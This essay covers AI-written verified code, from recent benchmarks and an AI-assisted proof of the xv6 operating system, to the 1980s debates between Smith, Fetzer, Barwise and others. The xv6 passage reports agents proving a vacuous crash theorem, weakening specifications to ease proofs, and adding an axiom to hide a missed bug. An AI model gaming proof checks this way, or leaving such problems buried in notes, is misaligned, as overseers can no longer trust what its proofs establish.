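*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications. The specifications were in Dafny, Lean and Verus, an extension of the programming language Rust. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds assertions and loop invariants, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a proof checker called the kernel checks each step. The models did best in Dafny, but Dafny users have to trust the solver, which is far larger than a kernel.

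Three results from 2026 give a more mixed picture:

- *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on classical algorithms, whose correctness often depends on how a whole data structure fits together.
- *VeriContest* (2026) used competitive-programming problems in Rust. In one of its tasks, the model receives a correct program and a specification that experts have reviewed, and has to supply only the proof. The figures below come from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which repeats the original results.
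- Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 small problems in Lean. The agent starts from a description in English and has to write the specification, the program and the proofs.

| Source | What the model had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | program and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
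| *AlgoVeri* | program and proof | 7.8% in Lean |
| *VeriContest* | program only | 92% (GPT-5.5) |
| *VeriContest* | proof only | 14% (GPT-5.5) |
| Sosso and colleagues | specification, program and proofs | 59 of 161 for the best agent, by CLEVER's own scoring |

The percentages are not comparable, because the problems and the models differ. The last row is for CLEVER, which requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. When CLEVER first appeared, the best system solved one problem out of 161. Sosso and colleagues later judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On the problems with sound premises, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. This figure depends partly on the agents' own judgements of whether their specifications were valid,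 and Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements only for the strongest agent.

Most benchmark problems are easier than verifying real systems. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), existing benchmarks drawn from Rocq leave out concurrency (several processes running at once) and memory that several programs can change.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, in Rocq. The system has 6,657 lines of code and the proofs have about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. The example imagined by critics of program verification, which Dijkstra had called a caricature, had only about 67 lines of proof per line of code.

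Nobody read the 1.6 million lines, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich call the proofs irrelevant "at some level", provided that Rocq accepts them and they prove the right theorem. The work still uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Whenever the researchers changed the operating system, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, which weakens the critics' claim that a proof is useless once the program changes. But people had to do much of the design. The agents were poor at finding suitable abstractions, and the researchers' instructions to them were about three times as long as the paper.

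### What people still have to read

Even if no person wrote the program or the proof, somebody still has to read the theorem. At one stage of the xv6 project, the agents had proved a theorem meant to show that the file system survives a power failure. The theorem assumed that after every restart the machine would have a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the failure had left it. Rocq accepted the theorem because it was valid, although it proved nothing about crashes. The agents had recorded the problem in their project notes, in a long list of details that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. The two learnt of it when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

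Early in the project, agents also changed the specifications of individual functions to make them easier to prove. This turned out to be less dangerous because the final theorem, which is about what the whole system prints on its screen, does not mention those specifications. If one of them is too weak to support the final theorem, the final proof fails. The researchers could therefore read the intermediate specifications less carefully and concentrate on the final theorem.

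Readers also need the list of axioms. While trying to prove one function correct, an agent missed a bug in it, changed the program and added a new axiom to cover the gap. An axiom needs no proof, so the kernel would accept whatever followed from it. The xv6 project guards against this by automatically reporting every axiom the final theorem depends on.

The security company Trail of Bits describes a similar case in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a very short "proof" that Lean marked as correct. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. By its logical definition the function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The proof derived a contradiction from this mismatch by using a shortcut that accepts the results of compiled code. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have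 seen three standard ones and a fourth that came from the shortcut.

Software can do some of this reading. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for common faults in statements. One check searches for a counterexample. Another tries to prove that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, as when a theorem assumes a number is both less than and greater than zero. A third flags axioms and missing proofs. VeriContest tests each specification on wrong answers as well as right ones, since a trivial specification would accept the wrong ones.

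The risk of a trivial specification is greatest when the model writes its own. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) sets 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python in which the model writes both the program and the specification. A model succeeds only if the verifier accepts its program and its specification covers a list of requirements that somebody had to draw up for the benchmark.

Even a sound specification may omit something the user asked for. In *AlgoVeri*, some programs met the formal specification but not the instructions about which algorithm to use or how fast it had to be. Excluding these programs lowered the Dafny score of one model, Gemini-3 Flash, by about 15%.

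A trusted existing program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of existing programs and proved that the new versions behave the same way. Nobody had to write or read a new specification, though any bug in the old program became part of the requirement.

People are not especially reliable at this kind of reading. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared AI-generated specifications with ones that people had written and checked for VERINA, another Lean benchmark. Among 188 problems, the generated specifications departed from the intended meaning in 5 cases, while the human ones were inconsistent with the problem descriptions in 16.

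## How can anyone know that the specification is right?

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification describes what people need. Critics of program verification raised this problem in 1979. Most advocates acknowledged it but thought people could do more about it than the critics allowed.

### From an informal wish to a formal text

De Millo and colleagues made two objections that don't depend on who reads the proofs. One concerns how a specification comes about. People start with an informal idea of what they want, and the step from that idea to a formal program has to be informal, because a formal proof can only connect one formal statement to another. A programmer could write a second, more basic specification and prove that the original follows from it, but somebody would then have to judge whether the second one matched the idea.

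The three critics did not mind this informality, but they were distressed to learn that anyone disputed it. They wondered how people who insisted on formal proof reconciled the step with their views.

Their other objection was that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails during development, programmers change it with the specification in front of them, or they change the specification based on what they learnt from the program. De Millo and colleagues thought this was a normal part of design and did not want anyone to stop, but it means the program and specification may contain the same mistakes.

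This objection is right that the proof is no evidence that the specification is correct, but it goes too far in saying that the proof has no value. Suppose a payroll program pays overtime after 40 hours, and somebody copies that figure from the program into the specification. A proof still establishes that the program follows the 40-hour rule for every employee. But if the employment contract sets the threshold at 38 hours, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

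De Millo and colleagues added that nobody believes the specification of a compiler or operating system is complete.

### Smith and the rising moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, took the objection further in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a 1985 congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The paper (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar signals had reflected off the rising moon, a possibility the system's designers had not predicted. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) adds that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9%.

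Accounts differ on how the officers recognised the mistake. According to Smith, they held an informal conference and thought an attack very unlikely, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith relied on a 1972 book that cited newspaper stories. Thompson writes in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that a Canadian air marshal ordered a check, which took 15 to 20 minutes. All three authors name the moon as the cause.

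Nobody had proved the 1960 system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would probably not have helped. If nobody thought of the moon when writing the specification, a program could meet that specification and still raise the alarm.

Smith explained this in terms of models. To write a program that deals with the world, people first need a model, which is a simplified description of the part that matters. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on metal detectors under the road and a model of how much metal a vehicle contains. Bicycles contain too little, so their riders may wait a long time. Smith also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the tractor was slower than the model assumed. A model has to leave things out, or nobody could calculate with it, but the lights control real traffic, including whatever the model omits.

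Model theory, a branch of logic, precisely describes how formal statements relate to a model. It does not cover how the model relates to the world, and Smith said that no theory did. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call their work proofs of "relative consistency" rather than "proofs of correctness", because the proofs show that two descriptions agree.

A specification can also fail to capture a simple intention. Smith imagined asking for a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, a program may answer 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the specification also rules out 1 as a factor, the program may answer −1 and −14.

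Smith's refrigerator example shows that a specification can be too weak and too strict at once. A buyer might specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and a limit on power. A cold plastic bag could meet these terms, while a good refrigerator would break them if somebody put a running toaster inside it. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which a program lacks.

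These examples do not show how often specifications cause serious harm. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, wrote in a later column, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." If she is right, verifying code more thoroughly would prevent few of these accidents. But developers of dangerous systems usually test their code heavily, so coding mistakes may be rarer there than in ordinary software.

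### Which specifications can people settle?

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, agreed that proving a program correct does not guarantee that it does what people intend, and said that almost everyone working on verification accepted this. But he denied that this limit applies to every program. If somebody wants the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the mathematical definition is exactly what they want, with no approximate model in between. Smith himself had called the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics.

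Ladkin also rejected Smith's claim that all abstraction distorts its subject to some degree. A statement that a jacket is red can be true even if it leaves out the jacket's size. He also argued that if people had access to the world only through models, they could not tell whether any model resembled it. The false alarm supports this argument, because the officers found out that something was wrong with the system.

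However, people can compare a model with the world and still not know everything they should compare. Nobody has a complete list of the things that might reflect a radar signal, and Ladkin accepted that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether a missile-warning system matches its users' intentions. Smith's factoring problem led to two mistakes, but it is easier because mathematicians have a standard definition of prime factors that the programmer could have used.

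### Software that nobody could try out

Smith wrote during a debate about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, popularly known as Star Wars. An official study estimated that the system would need at least ten million lines of code. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the project's computing and published essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the software. He pointed out that the defenders would not know in advance exactly what an enemy would launch, so they could not fully specify what the software had to do. A proof based on an incomplete specification would mean little. Borning cites Parnas's criticism of program verification as a way to produce this software.

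People usually accept a program because it has worked for some time where they need it, and Smith regarded a proof as extra insurance at best. Borning notes that nobody could test the whole missile defence under battle conditions without a nuclear war. Developers could test it in a simulation instead, but they would build that from a model too. If they forgot the moon when they wrote the specification, they would probably leave it out of the simulation as well.

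Thompson contrasts this with a billing program that sends customers a bill for £0.00 because nobody thought about people who had used nothing. The company can apologise and correct the rule. Thompson's warning applies to systems where people both cannot list all the relevant situations beforehand and cannot accept failures as a way of learning.

The 1960 alarm meets only one of these conditions. Nobody had predicted the moon's reflection, but as Borning says, routine use soon uncovers a fault like that. He was more worried about faults that appear only during an international crisis, because nobody can create several crises to test the system.

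Smith also described a dilemma about human operators. A system that leaves them out is easier to specify, but people had caught the mistake in 1960. Operators can also make things worse, as they did in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Ladkin's answer was to specify how the system will behave if the operators do what their manual requires. This makes the claim precise, but somebody still has to find out whether operators follow the manual.

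### McCarthy's landing program

McCarthy proposed a similar division in his 1989 draft. He took it from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who distinguished commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. In McCarthy's terms, an illocutionary specification relates a program's outputs to its inputs and stored data, while a perlocutionary specification describes the effect the outputs should have on the world.

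His example was a program that takes over some of an airport control tower's work. It can detect whether a pilot has asked to land, whether a plane has landed and cleared the runway, whether a plane is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can tell a pilot to land, to follow another plane or to slow down.

The illocutionary specification includes the rule that the program clears a plane to land only after its inputs indicate that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program obeys this rule is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely. McCarthy said that whether they do becomes a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and planes behave.

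He suggested using such a theory to prove that a program which meets the first specification will also meet the second. He did not write out a proof, but a small part might go like this. Plane B is due to land after plane A, and we want to show that B does not touch down while A is still on the runway:

1. Pilots land only when the program has cleared them. This is an assumption about pilots and radio messages.
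2. The program clears B only after its sensors report that A has landed and left the runway. This follows from the program text.
3. The sensors report this only when it is true. This is an assumption about equipment.
4. Therefore A has left the runway before B touches down.

This argument does not show that the runway is empty. A maintenance truck may have driven onto it, and McCarthy's list of assumptions covers sensors, communications, pilots and planes but not trucks. Anyone trying to prove that the runway is empty would find that they had to assume nothing else is on it. Someone trying to prove only that A and B do not collide might never think of a truck.

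The same method would have been useful for the radar at Thule. A proof that the system raises an alarm only when missiles are coming would depend on the assumption that nothing else produces the same signals. Once someone writes that assumption down, others can look for exceptions. Smith agreed that proofs help in this way, because they force people to make their model explicit.

### Barwise on programs and systems

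In the same month as McCarthy's draft, the logician Jon Barwise drew a related distinction in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. For Barwise, a proof of program correctness shows that a program carries out a chosen algorithm, whereas computer system correctness means that the machine carries out the intended task in the real world. Proving system correctness would also require showing that the algorithm is the right one, given a model of the machine's users and surroundings.

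Barwise thought program verification was an effective way to make programs more reliable, but said that people seldom addressed whether the algorithm was right. Many so-called bugs arise because designers failed to anticipate a situation or a use. A model of the user might have to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants from it and how quickly she can use a mouse. Barwise thought modelling a user was far harder than modelling a computer or the solar system.

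Barwise also answered Smith's complaint that no theory connects models with the world. In applied mathematics, people usually come to trust a model because its predictions succeed, and they revise it when its predictions fail. They can be justified in relying on it without a proof that it fits. This is a good answer for aircraft wings and bills, where engineers can make many trials and survive the failures, but not for missile defence. Barwise admitted that after a failure in a critical system, nobody might be left to redesign the model.

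### Ways to find mistakes in a specification

McCarthy briefly advised that redundant specifications help when one may be wrong. In Smith's factoring problem, one person might rule out 1 as a factor, while another requires both factors to lie between 1 and C. If C is 14, the answer −1 and −14 satisfies the first specification but not the second, and the disagreement would alert somebody to the mistake. This works best when the two people make different mistakes, which is the critics' point about independence applied to specifications.

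Redundancy can help even with events that nobody has foreseen, if the safeguards use different kinds of evidence. By the 1980s American procedures required radar to confirm a warning from satellites, which detected the heat of missile engines. A reflection from the moon might set off the radar, but it would be unlikely to register as a burning engine on a satellite. Borning warns that supposedly independent safeguards can fail together, as when a fire in one cable tray disabled many safety systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975. Redundancy also adds complexity, and a synchronisation fault arising from backup arrangements delayed the first space shuttle launch.

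A prototype, an early working version that people can try, is better for finding mistakes they recognise on sight. Someone who expected 2 and 7 would immediately object to 1 and 14. A prototype radar left running at Thule would probably have detected the moon before anyone relied on its warnings. But a short trial is unlikely to include rare events, and designers who choose their own tests test the situations they have already thought of.

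People can also prove things about the specification before anyone writes the program. Borning mentions proofs that a specification does not contradict itself and that it prescribes an action for every possible input. The factoring problem shows what such a check can find:

| Specification for whole numbers A and B | Permitted answers for 14 | Permitted answers for 13 |
|---|---|---|
| A × B = C | 1 and 14; 2 and 7; −1 and −14; −2 and −7 | 1 and 13; −1 and −13 |
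| A × B = C, and neither is 1 | 2 and 7; −1 and −14; −2 and −7 | −1 and −13 |
| A × B = C, and both are greater than 1 | 2 and 7 | none |

Trying to prove that the last specification always permits an answer would reveal that it permits none for prime numbers such as 13. The first specification would pass this check, even though it permits the useless answer 1 and 14. Similarly, proving that the Thule system had a response to every radar signal would not have shown that its response to the moon was wrong.

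Another approach is to prove that a long specification has a short, important property. Borning's example is a computer system that holds information at several levels of secrecy, whose designers prove that information cannot flow from a higher level to a lower one. People still have to think of the property, but they can judge it more easily than the whole specification, much as Kaashoek and Zeldovich could concentrate on their final theorem.

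Since all these methods can miss something, a verified program still needs safeguards for situations outside its specification. A Hoare triple guarantees nothing when its precondition is false. De Millo and colleagues quoted the notes on Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. According to the notes, the language made no special provision for exceptions because its designers expected every program to be verified. A program that checks its inputs while running can stop or alert someone when a precondition fails, even if nobody predicted the cause.

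## Can a mathematical proof guarantee what a physical computer does?

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, argued in September 1988 that a proof does not guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program, even if the specification is exactly what people want and a reliable checker has accepted every step of the proof. A computer is a physical object, and people can learn how physical objects behave only from experience.

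His article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, led to an angry correspondence, partly about whether the journal should have printed it. He defended the argument in letters, papers and online discussions for more than a decade.

### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer began by arguing that the critics of 1979, De Millo and colleagues, had given the wrong reason for doubting program verification, because a proof that nobody reads may still be a proof. He counted only formal proofs as proofs, and called the informal ones that mathematicians mostly publish "proof sketches". As Barwise explains, Fetzer thought the social process only helps people decide which sketches they could fill in to make real proofs.

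Fetzer then distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, as abstract as the number 17. Hoare's example is the procedure of subtracting y from x until the remainder is smaller than y. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is a causal model of an algorithm. Once loaded into a machine, it makes the machine do things.

Fetzer called proofs about abstract objects absolute verification, and these can be conclusive. Proofs about physical objects, which he called relative verification, are always inconclusive because they need premises about how those objects behave, and the premises may turn out to be false.

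James Fetzer concluded that program verification "is not even a theoretical possibility" as a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. He thought the term hid this because it covered both algorithms and programs.

Hoare's division program can illustrate the point. Suppose it divides 17 by 5 on a machine with a faulty memory cell. After the first pass r is 12, or 1100 in binary. The fault changes one bit and r becomes 1000, which is 8:

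| Point in the run | Sound machine | Faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | r = 17, q = 0 | r = 17, q = 0 |
| After pass 1 | r = 12, q = 1 | r = 12, q = 1 |
| Before pass 2 | r = 12, q = 1 | r = 8, q = 1 |
| After pass 2 | r = 7, q = 2 | r = 3, q = 2, so stop |
| After pass 3 | r = 2, q = 3, so stop | |

The faulty machine gives a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 3, instead of a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Hoare's twelve-line proof is still valid, but it relies on the rule that r keeps its value until the program changes it, which is not true on this machine.

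### What Fetzer conceded

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who worked on verification, summarised Fetzer's position in a letter to the journal. They took him to argue that program verification aims to guarantee performance, that such a guarantee is possible for algorithms but not for programs that a machine can execute, and that people have little to gain and much to lose by seeking guarantees they cannot have. According to Barwise, Fetzer called the summary perfectly reasonable, provided that advocates of verification did believe, openly or implicitly, that this was its aim.

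Many readers took Fetzer to mean that verification was useless. He denied this in his March 1989 reply to ten computer scientists, which appeared in "Editorial Process Verification" in *Communications of the ACM*. He said that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program performs.

Fetzer also conceded that verification could be applied mathematics, which in his terms describes structures that are supposed to have physical counterparts, unlike the abstract structures of pure mathematics. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), he wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, citing pages in his 1988 article and two later pieces.

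However, in a letter answering an August 2002 column in Communications of the ACM, he still claimed that only empirical procedures, such as testing, debugging and building prototypes, are the right kind of method for predicting what a physical system will do. He allowed that formal methods can help to make programs correct, especially programs small enough for people to discuss their proofs.

Most of Fetzer's opponents accepted that proofs never give certainty about a machine, but still thought they were an excellent way to predict what it will do.

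### Modelling the machine down to its gates

Bevier, Smith and Young thought that the gap between mathematics and machine becomes very small if people describe the machine in enough detail. A processor consists of logic gates, small circuits that each carry out one simple operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers can connect a program to the gates with a series of proofs. They prove that the program meets its specification if the machine's instructions behave as described, that the instructions do so if the processor follows its design, and that the design works if the gates do. Together, the proofs show that if the gates behave as modelled, the system behaves as specified, which J Strother Moore, Boyer's co-author, called a "startling claim" in 1989.

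Fetzer quoted this at a computing conference in 1990 and joked afterwards that it would be welcome news to makers of sports cars and commanders of cruise missiles. Charles Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replied that an engine will also behave as predicted if its components behave as modelled, which he considered a tautology.

Both men made Moore's claim sound more trivial than it is. A designer can connect working gates into a circuit that divides numbers incorrectly. The claim is true of a particular system only if its design is correct, and the proofs show that the design is correct.

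Bevier and his colleagues admitted that physical gates do not always behave like mathematical ones. But they argued that if Fetzer denied any relation between a physical AND gate and the AND function, he would have to deny that any mathematical model of reality can be useful, which would make physical science impossible. They considered program verification a physical science, which aims at highly accurate predictions rather than mathematical certainty.

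This is a good answer to Fetzer's claim about prediction, but it doesn't address his claim about certainty. Barwise noticed that those who gave this answer were backing away from Hoare's claim that people could use purely deductive reasoning to find out all the consequences of executing a program.

People also have to find out by experience whether the remaining gap is small. A real gate takes time to settle on its output and may fail if it gets too hot. A factory may also make a chip that differs from its design. Proofs at the higher levels don't remove these risks, but they let engineers concentrate on measuring the hardware, which they know how to do.

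The ten computer scientists had told Fetzer that researchers were already applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. He answered that these were physical things too, and that only inconclusive methods apply to physical things. He had also written that programs in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. He now admitted that this might be literally false, but maintained that such programs were no easier to verify than programs in other languages.

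### Mistaking a model for the thing itself

Barwise thought the dispute touched on an old puzzle about how mathematics can apply to the physical world. He described two ways to apply it. People can state principles that seem true of the world and derive their consequences, as they do in geometry, or they can build a mathematical model of something in the world and prove theorems about the model. Either way, the results hold for the world only if the principles are true or the model fits, and this usually can't be proved mathematically.

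Barwise used the name Fallacy of Identification for the mistake of treating a model as the thing it models. Mathematicians often treat the two as the same while looking for a proof, because their intuitions about the real thing guide them. He did not object to this, as long as they remembered the difference afterward.

Barwise thought Fetzer was clearer than his opponents about the difference between a computer and a model of one, but that he drew too gloomy a conclusion from it. If the evidence that the model fits is as good as it is elsewhere in applied mathematics, people have no more reason to doubt a theorem about a computer than any other theorem in the field.

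Fetzer's argument works only if computers are a special case, and the only reason Barwise could find for treating them as one was that programs cause things to happen. He replied that a proof is about the program as a type, such as the text of Hoare's division program, while a physical copy of the program drives the machine. Engineers understand very well how such copies drive machines, so they can model that too. Barwise considered the models of computers used in verification better than average for applied mathematics.

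Barwise did accuse Fetzer of the fallacy in another respect, for treating formal proofs as proofs themselves when they are only a mathematical model of them. People had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians invented formal languages. Barwise repeated the logician Georg Kreisel's observation that 99% of mathematicians do not know the rules of any formal system, yet still give correct proofs. Mathematicians often prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry, and Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this.

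The accusation weakens what Fetzer said about the critics of 1979, who thought a proof was something people discuss and come to accept, but it does not affect his argument about machines. A proof about a physical object needs physical premises whether it is in ordinary English or a formal language.

In his letter about the 2002 column, Fetzer wrote that Barwise had accused him of confusing the text of a program with executable code, but Barwise had not written that. Fetzer replied that a program models the solution to a problem, a programming language models a machine that may exist only in the abstract, and machine language models the target machine. He thought proofs could not guarantee that these models fit the world, just as checking blueprints cannot guarantee that somebody has built a house properly.

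The comparison is apt, but it also shows why the proofs are useful. A house built exactly to faulty blueprints may still fall down, so checking the blueprints is worthwhile even though builders also make mistakes.

In a later blog post, egdaylight complains that computer scientists still often say "computer program" when they mean a representation of a mathematical model of the program, and that they have not taken Fetzer's objection seriously.

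### Proof as evidence

In April 1989 the journal published an article by John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom its editor had invited to put the dispute into perspective. They blamed verification's advocates for overselling it, and said Fetzer had overlooked the difference between the reason why something is so and a reason for believing it.

Dobson and Randell thought Fetzer had mistaken proofs for explanations of why a program runs correctly, when they are only evidence that it will. A falling barometer, similarly, is a good reason to expect a storm but does not cause one. When a machine answers 3, remainder 2, the electronics produce that answer, and the proof of the division program only gives people a reason to expect it. Dobson and Randell said that a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. They also said that nobody can prove the hypothesis that a program will execute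 correctly, although a failure can refute it.

Fetzer agreed with the last point. He later called programs conjectures about the world, and said people often refute them when they try to run them. In his 1990 post, he cited Dobson and Randell for their view that the field's public image differed from its private reality, but did not discuss what they had said about evidence.

Their distinction does count against his claim about prediction, because evidence can be very strong without being conclusive. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Barwise that people can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. He also thought essentially everyone agreed with Fetzer that a strict mathematical proof cannot establish that a physical computer will execute a program correctly.

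The proof is useful even when the machine gives a wrong answer. If the machine outputs 2, remainder 3, an engineer with a valid proof of the division program knows that the fault lies in something covered by the proof's assumptions, such as the compiler or the memory, and not in the program text.

Engineers can also check some of these assumptions while the program is running. Martin recommended this in an online discussion, *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct* (Stevenson, 1990). He routinely proved his own programs, stated whatever he could not prove as an assumption, and added checks to the program that the assumption held. The division program could calculate r + y·q at the end and compare it with x. On the faulty machine this gives 3 + 5·2 = 13 instead of 17, so the program can report an error. The check runs on the same machine and may also go wrong, but one stray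 bit is unlikely to corrupt both the answer and the check so that they agree.

Martin used the name "Fetzer's Dilemma" for the question of how deductive mathematics can apply to a world that people know only through observation. He thought engineers could almost ignore it, as long as they also tested the finished program on a real machine. He and Fetzer insulted each other publicly for weeks, and Fetzer mocked Martin's spelling. But Fetzer's reply to his critics, *Philosophical aspects of program verification* (1991), lists a technical report that he and Martin wrote together.

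### A specification that no machine can break

Peter Ladkin thought he could refute Fetzer in two lines. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) explains that people verify a program by comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the machine either prints 3 or does not print 3", every program meets it on any machine, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin concluded that verification is possible and that Fetzer's argument fails because it leaves out specifications.

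The example refutes Fetzer's statement that programs are not suitable subjects for deductive verification, if he meant all programs and all specifications. But the specification is useless, because even a machine with no power supply meets it. The example does not refute Fetzer's conclusion that verification cannot be both generally applicable and completely reliable, since a method that works only for empty specifications is not generally applicable.

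Ladkin's example is still helpful because it shows what people can prove about a machine without assuming anything about it. If a specification permits everything a machine could physically do, people can prove with certainty that the machine meets it, but they learn nothing about the machine. Any useful specification rules something out. Hoare's postcondition, for example, rules out the answer "2, remainder 3", which a machine with a bad memory cell can produce. To show that a particular machine will not produce that answer, people need a premise about that machine.

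In his 1996 paper, Ladkin suggested keeping hardware failures out of the proof by proving only that a system does P if its hardware is working correctly. This statement can be a theorem, and unlike the logical truth, it is useful. A manufacturer might promise it to a customer. But a customer who needs P still has to find out whether the hardware is working, and Ladkin said that people do not generally expect to settle that by mathematical proof.

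### Does the argument refute itself?

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and philosopher, agreed with Fetzer that physical causes are unreliable but accused him of refuting himself. He compared Fetzer to someone who rejects a rule of logic and then uses the same rule to argue against it.

One way to develop the charge is to consider how readers check Fetzer's argument. They use their brains, and perhaps pen and paper, all of which are physical and sometimes fail. If relying on something that might fail rules out verification, then nobody can verify Fetzer's argument either.

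This objection works against anyone who thinks fallible checks are worthless. Fetzer can answer that he never needed certainty. He can offer his argument as a good one while accepting that readers might have misjudged it, and it may still be sound.

But the charge makes absolute verification less special than it seems. A valid proof about abstract objects is conclusive, but people's belief that they have one depends on a brain or a proof checker. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted was about whole numbers, not machines. So people can be wrong about proofs of algorithms as well as proofs of programs, although there are more ways to be wrong about programs.

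### How small can the risk be?

If certainty is impossible, people can still ask how likely a verified system is to fail. A proof helps answer this because it limits the ways the system can violate its specification.

Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, quotes the assumptions listed by the project behind seL4, the verified core of an operating system. They concern assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and DMA (direct memory access, which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor). The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the method, and are not estimates for seL4:

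| Assumption | Chance that it fails within a year |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | 0.0010 |
| The boot code starts the machine in the right state | 0.0005 |
| The code that operates the hardware does what the proof assumes | 0.0010 |
| The hardware works as described | 0.0020 |
| No device overwrites protected memory | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | **0.0050** |

Suppose that the proof is valid, so that the system meets its specification whenever all five assumptions hold. If the system breaks its specification, at least one assumption must have failed. The chance that at least one fails cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances:

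P(system fails) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails) ≤ 0.0010 + 0.0005 + 0.0010 + 0.0020 + 0.0005 = 0.0050

The chance of failure within the year is therefore at most 0.5%. This limit holds whether or not the assumptions fail independently. If they do, the chance that at least one fails is 0.499%. The true chance of failure may be much lower than the limit, because an assumption can fail without doing any harm, for example when a stray bit lands in unused memory.

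More proofs can lower the limit. Paulson points out that people could in principle verify assembly code and boot code, and that the only question is the cost. In the example, this would cut the total by 0.0015, to 0.0035. But 0.0020 of that is for the hardware, and no proof about a model of the hardware can reduce the chance that a physical part breaks. Engineers would have to buy better parts or add spare ones.

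The same arithmetic applies to the proposal to model a machine down to its gates. If each gate has one chance in a billion of misbehaving during the year, two million gates contribute 0.0020, the figure in the table. Two billion gates would contribute 2, making the limit worthless because no probability is greater than 1. The gap between a mathematical gate and a physical one may be tiny, as Bevier and his colleagues said, but a large chip has so many gates that it is better to measure how often the whole chip fails.

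If the proof depends on an assumption that nobody listed, such as one about the temperature of the room, the real risk may be higher than the calculated total. Anyone who doubts the proof checker can add a row for it. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails, but the chance that a piece of unverified code contains a mistake is largely a matter of judgement. The total also covers only failures to meet the specification, so it leaves out any harm a system may do while meeting a bad specification.

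### Certainty and prediction

Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot guarantee that a machine will meet a specification if the specification rules out any behavior the machine is physically capable of. In his letter about the 2002 column, he wrote that he would be astonished if anyone still disagreed, and that in this sense the debate was over. Few of his opponents had wanted to disagree even in 1989. Whether advocates of verification had ever promised more than a proof can guarantee is a separate question.

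Geoff Clemm, who took part in the same online discussion as Martin, said he would be very happy with a program that malfunctioned only when the hardware added 1 and 1 and got 3. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets people abandon testing completely.

Fetzer was wrong to say that only empirical methods are suitable for predicting what a machine will do. Nobody will ever test the division program on more than a tiny fraction of its possible input pairs. Engineers who have tested the hardware and have a proof that the program terminates with the correct answer can predict the result for every pair with a positive divisor. Without the proof, they would have to guess that the untested pairs behave like the tested ones. They still need the tests, because otherwise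 they would have no reason to think that the machine follows the rules the proof depends on.

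## Had the advocates of verification promised certainty?

Fetzer's argument counts against the advocates of program verification only if they had claimed that a proof guarantees what a machine will do. In March 1989 ten computer scientists complained in *Communications of the ACM* that he had cited no published claim of this kind, and accused him of attacking a "straw man". Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare held this position.

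### The letter and the replies

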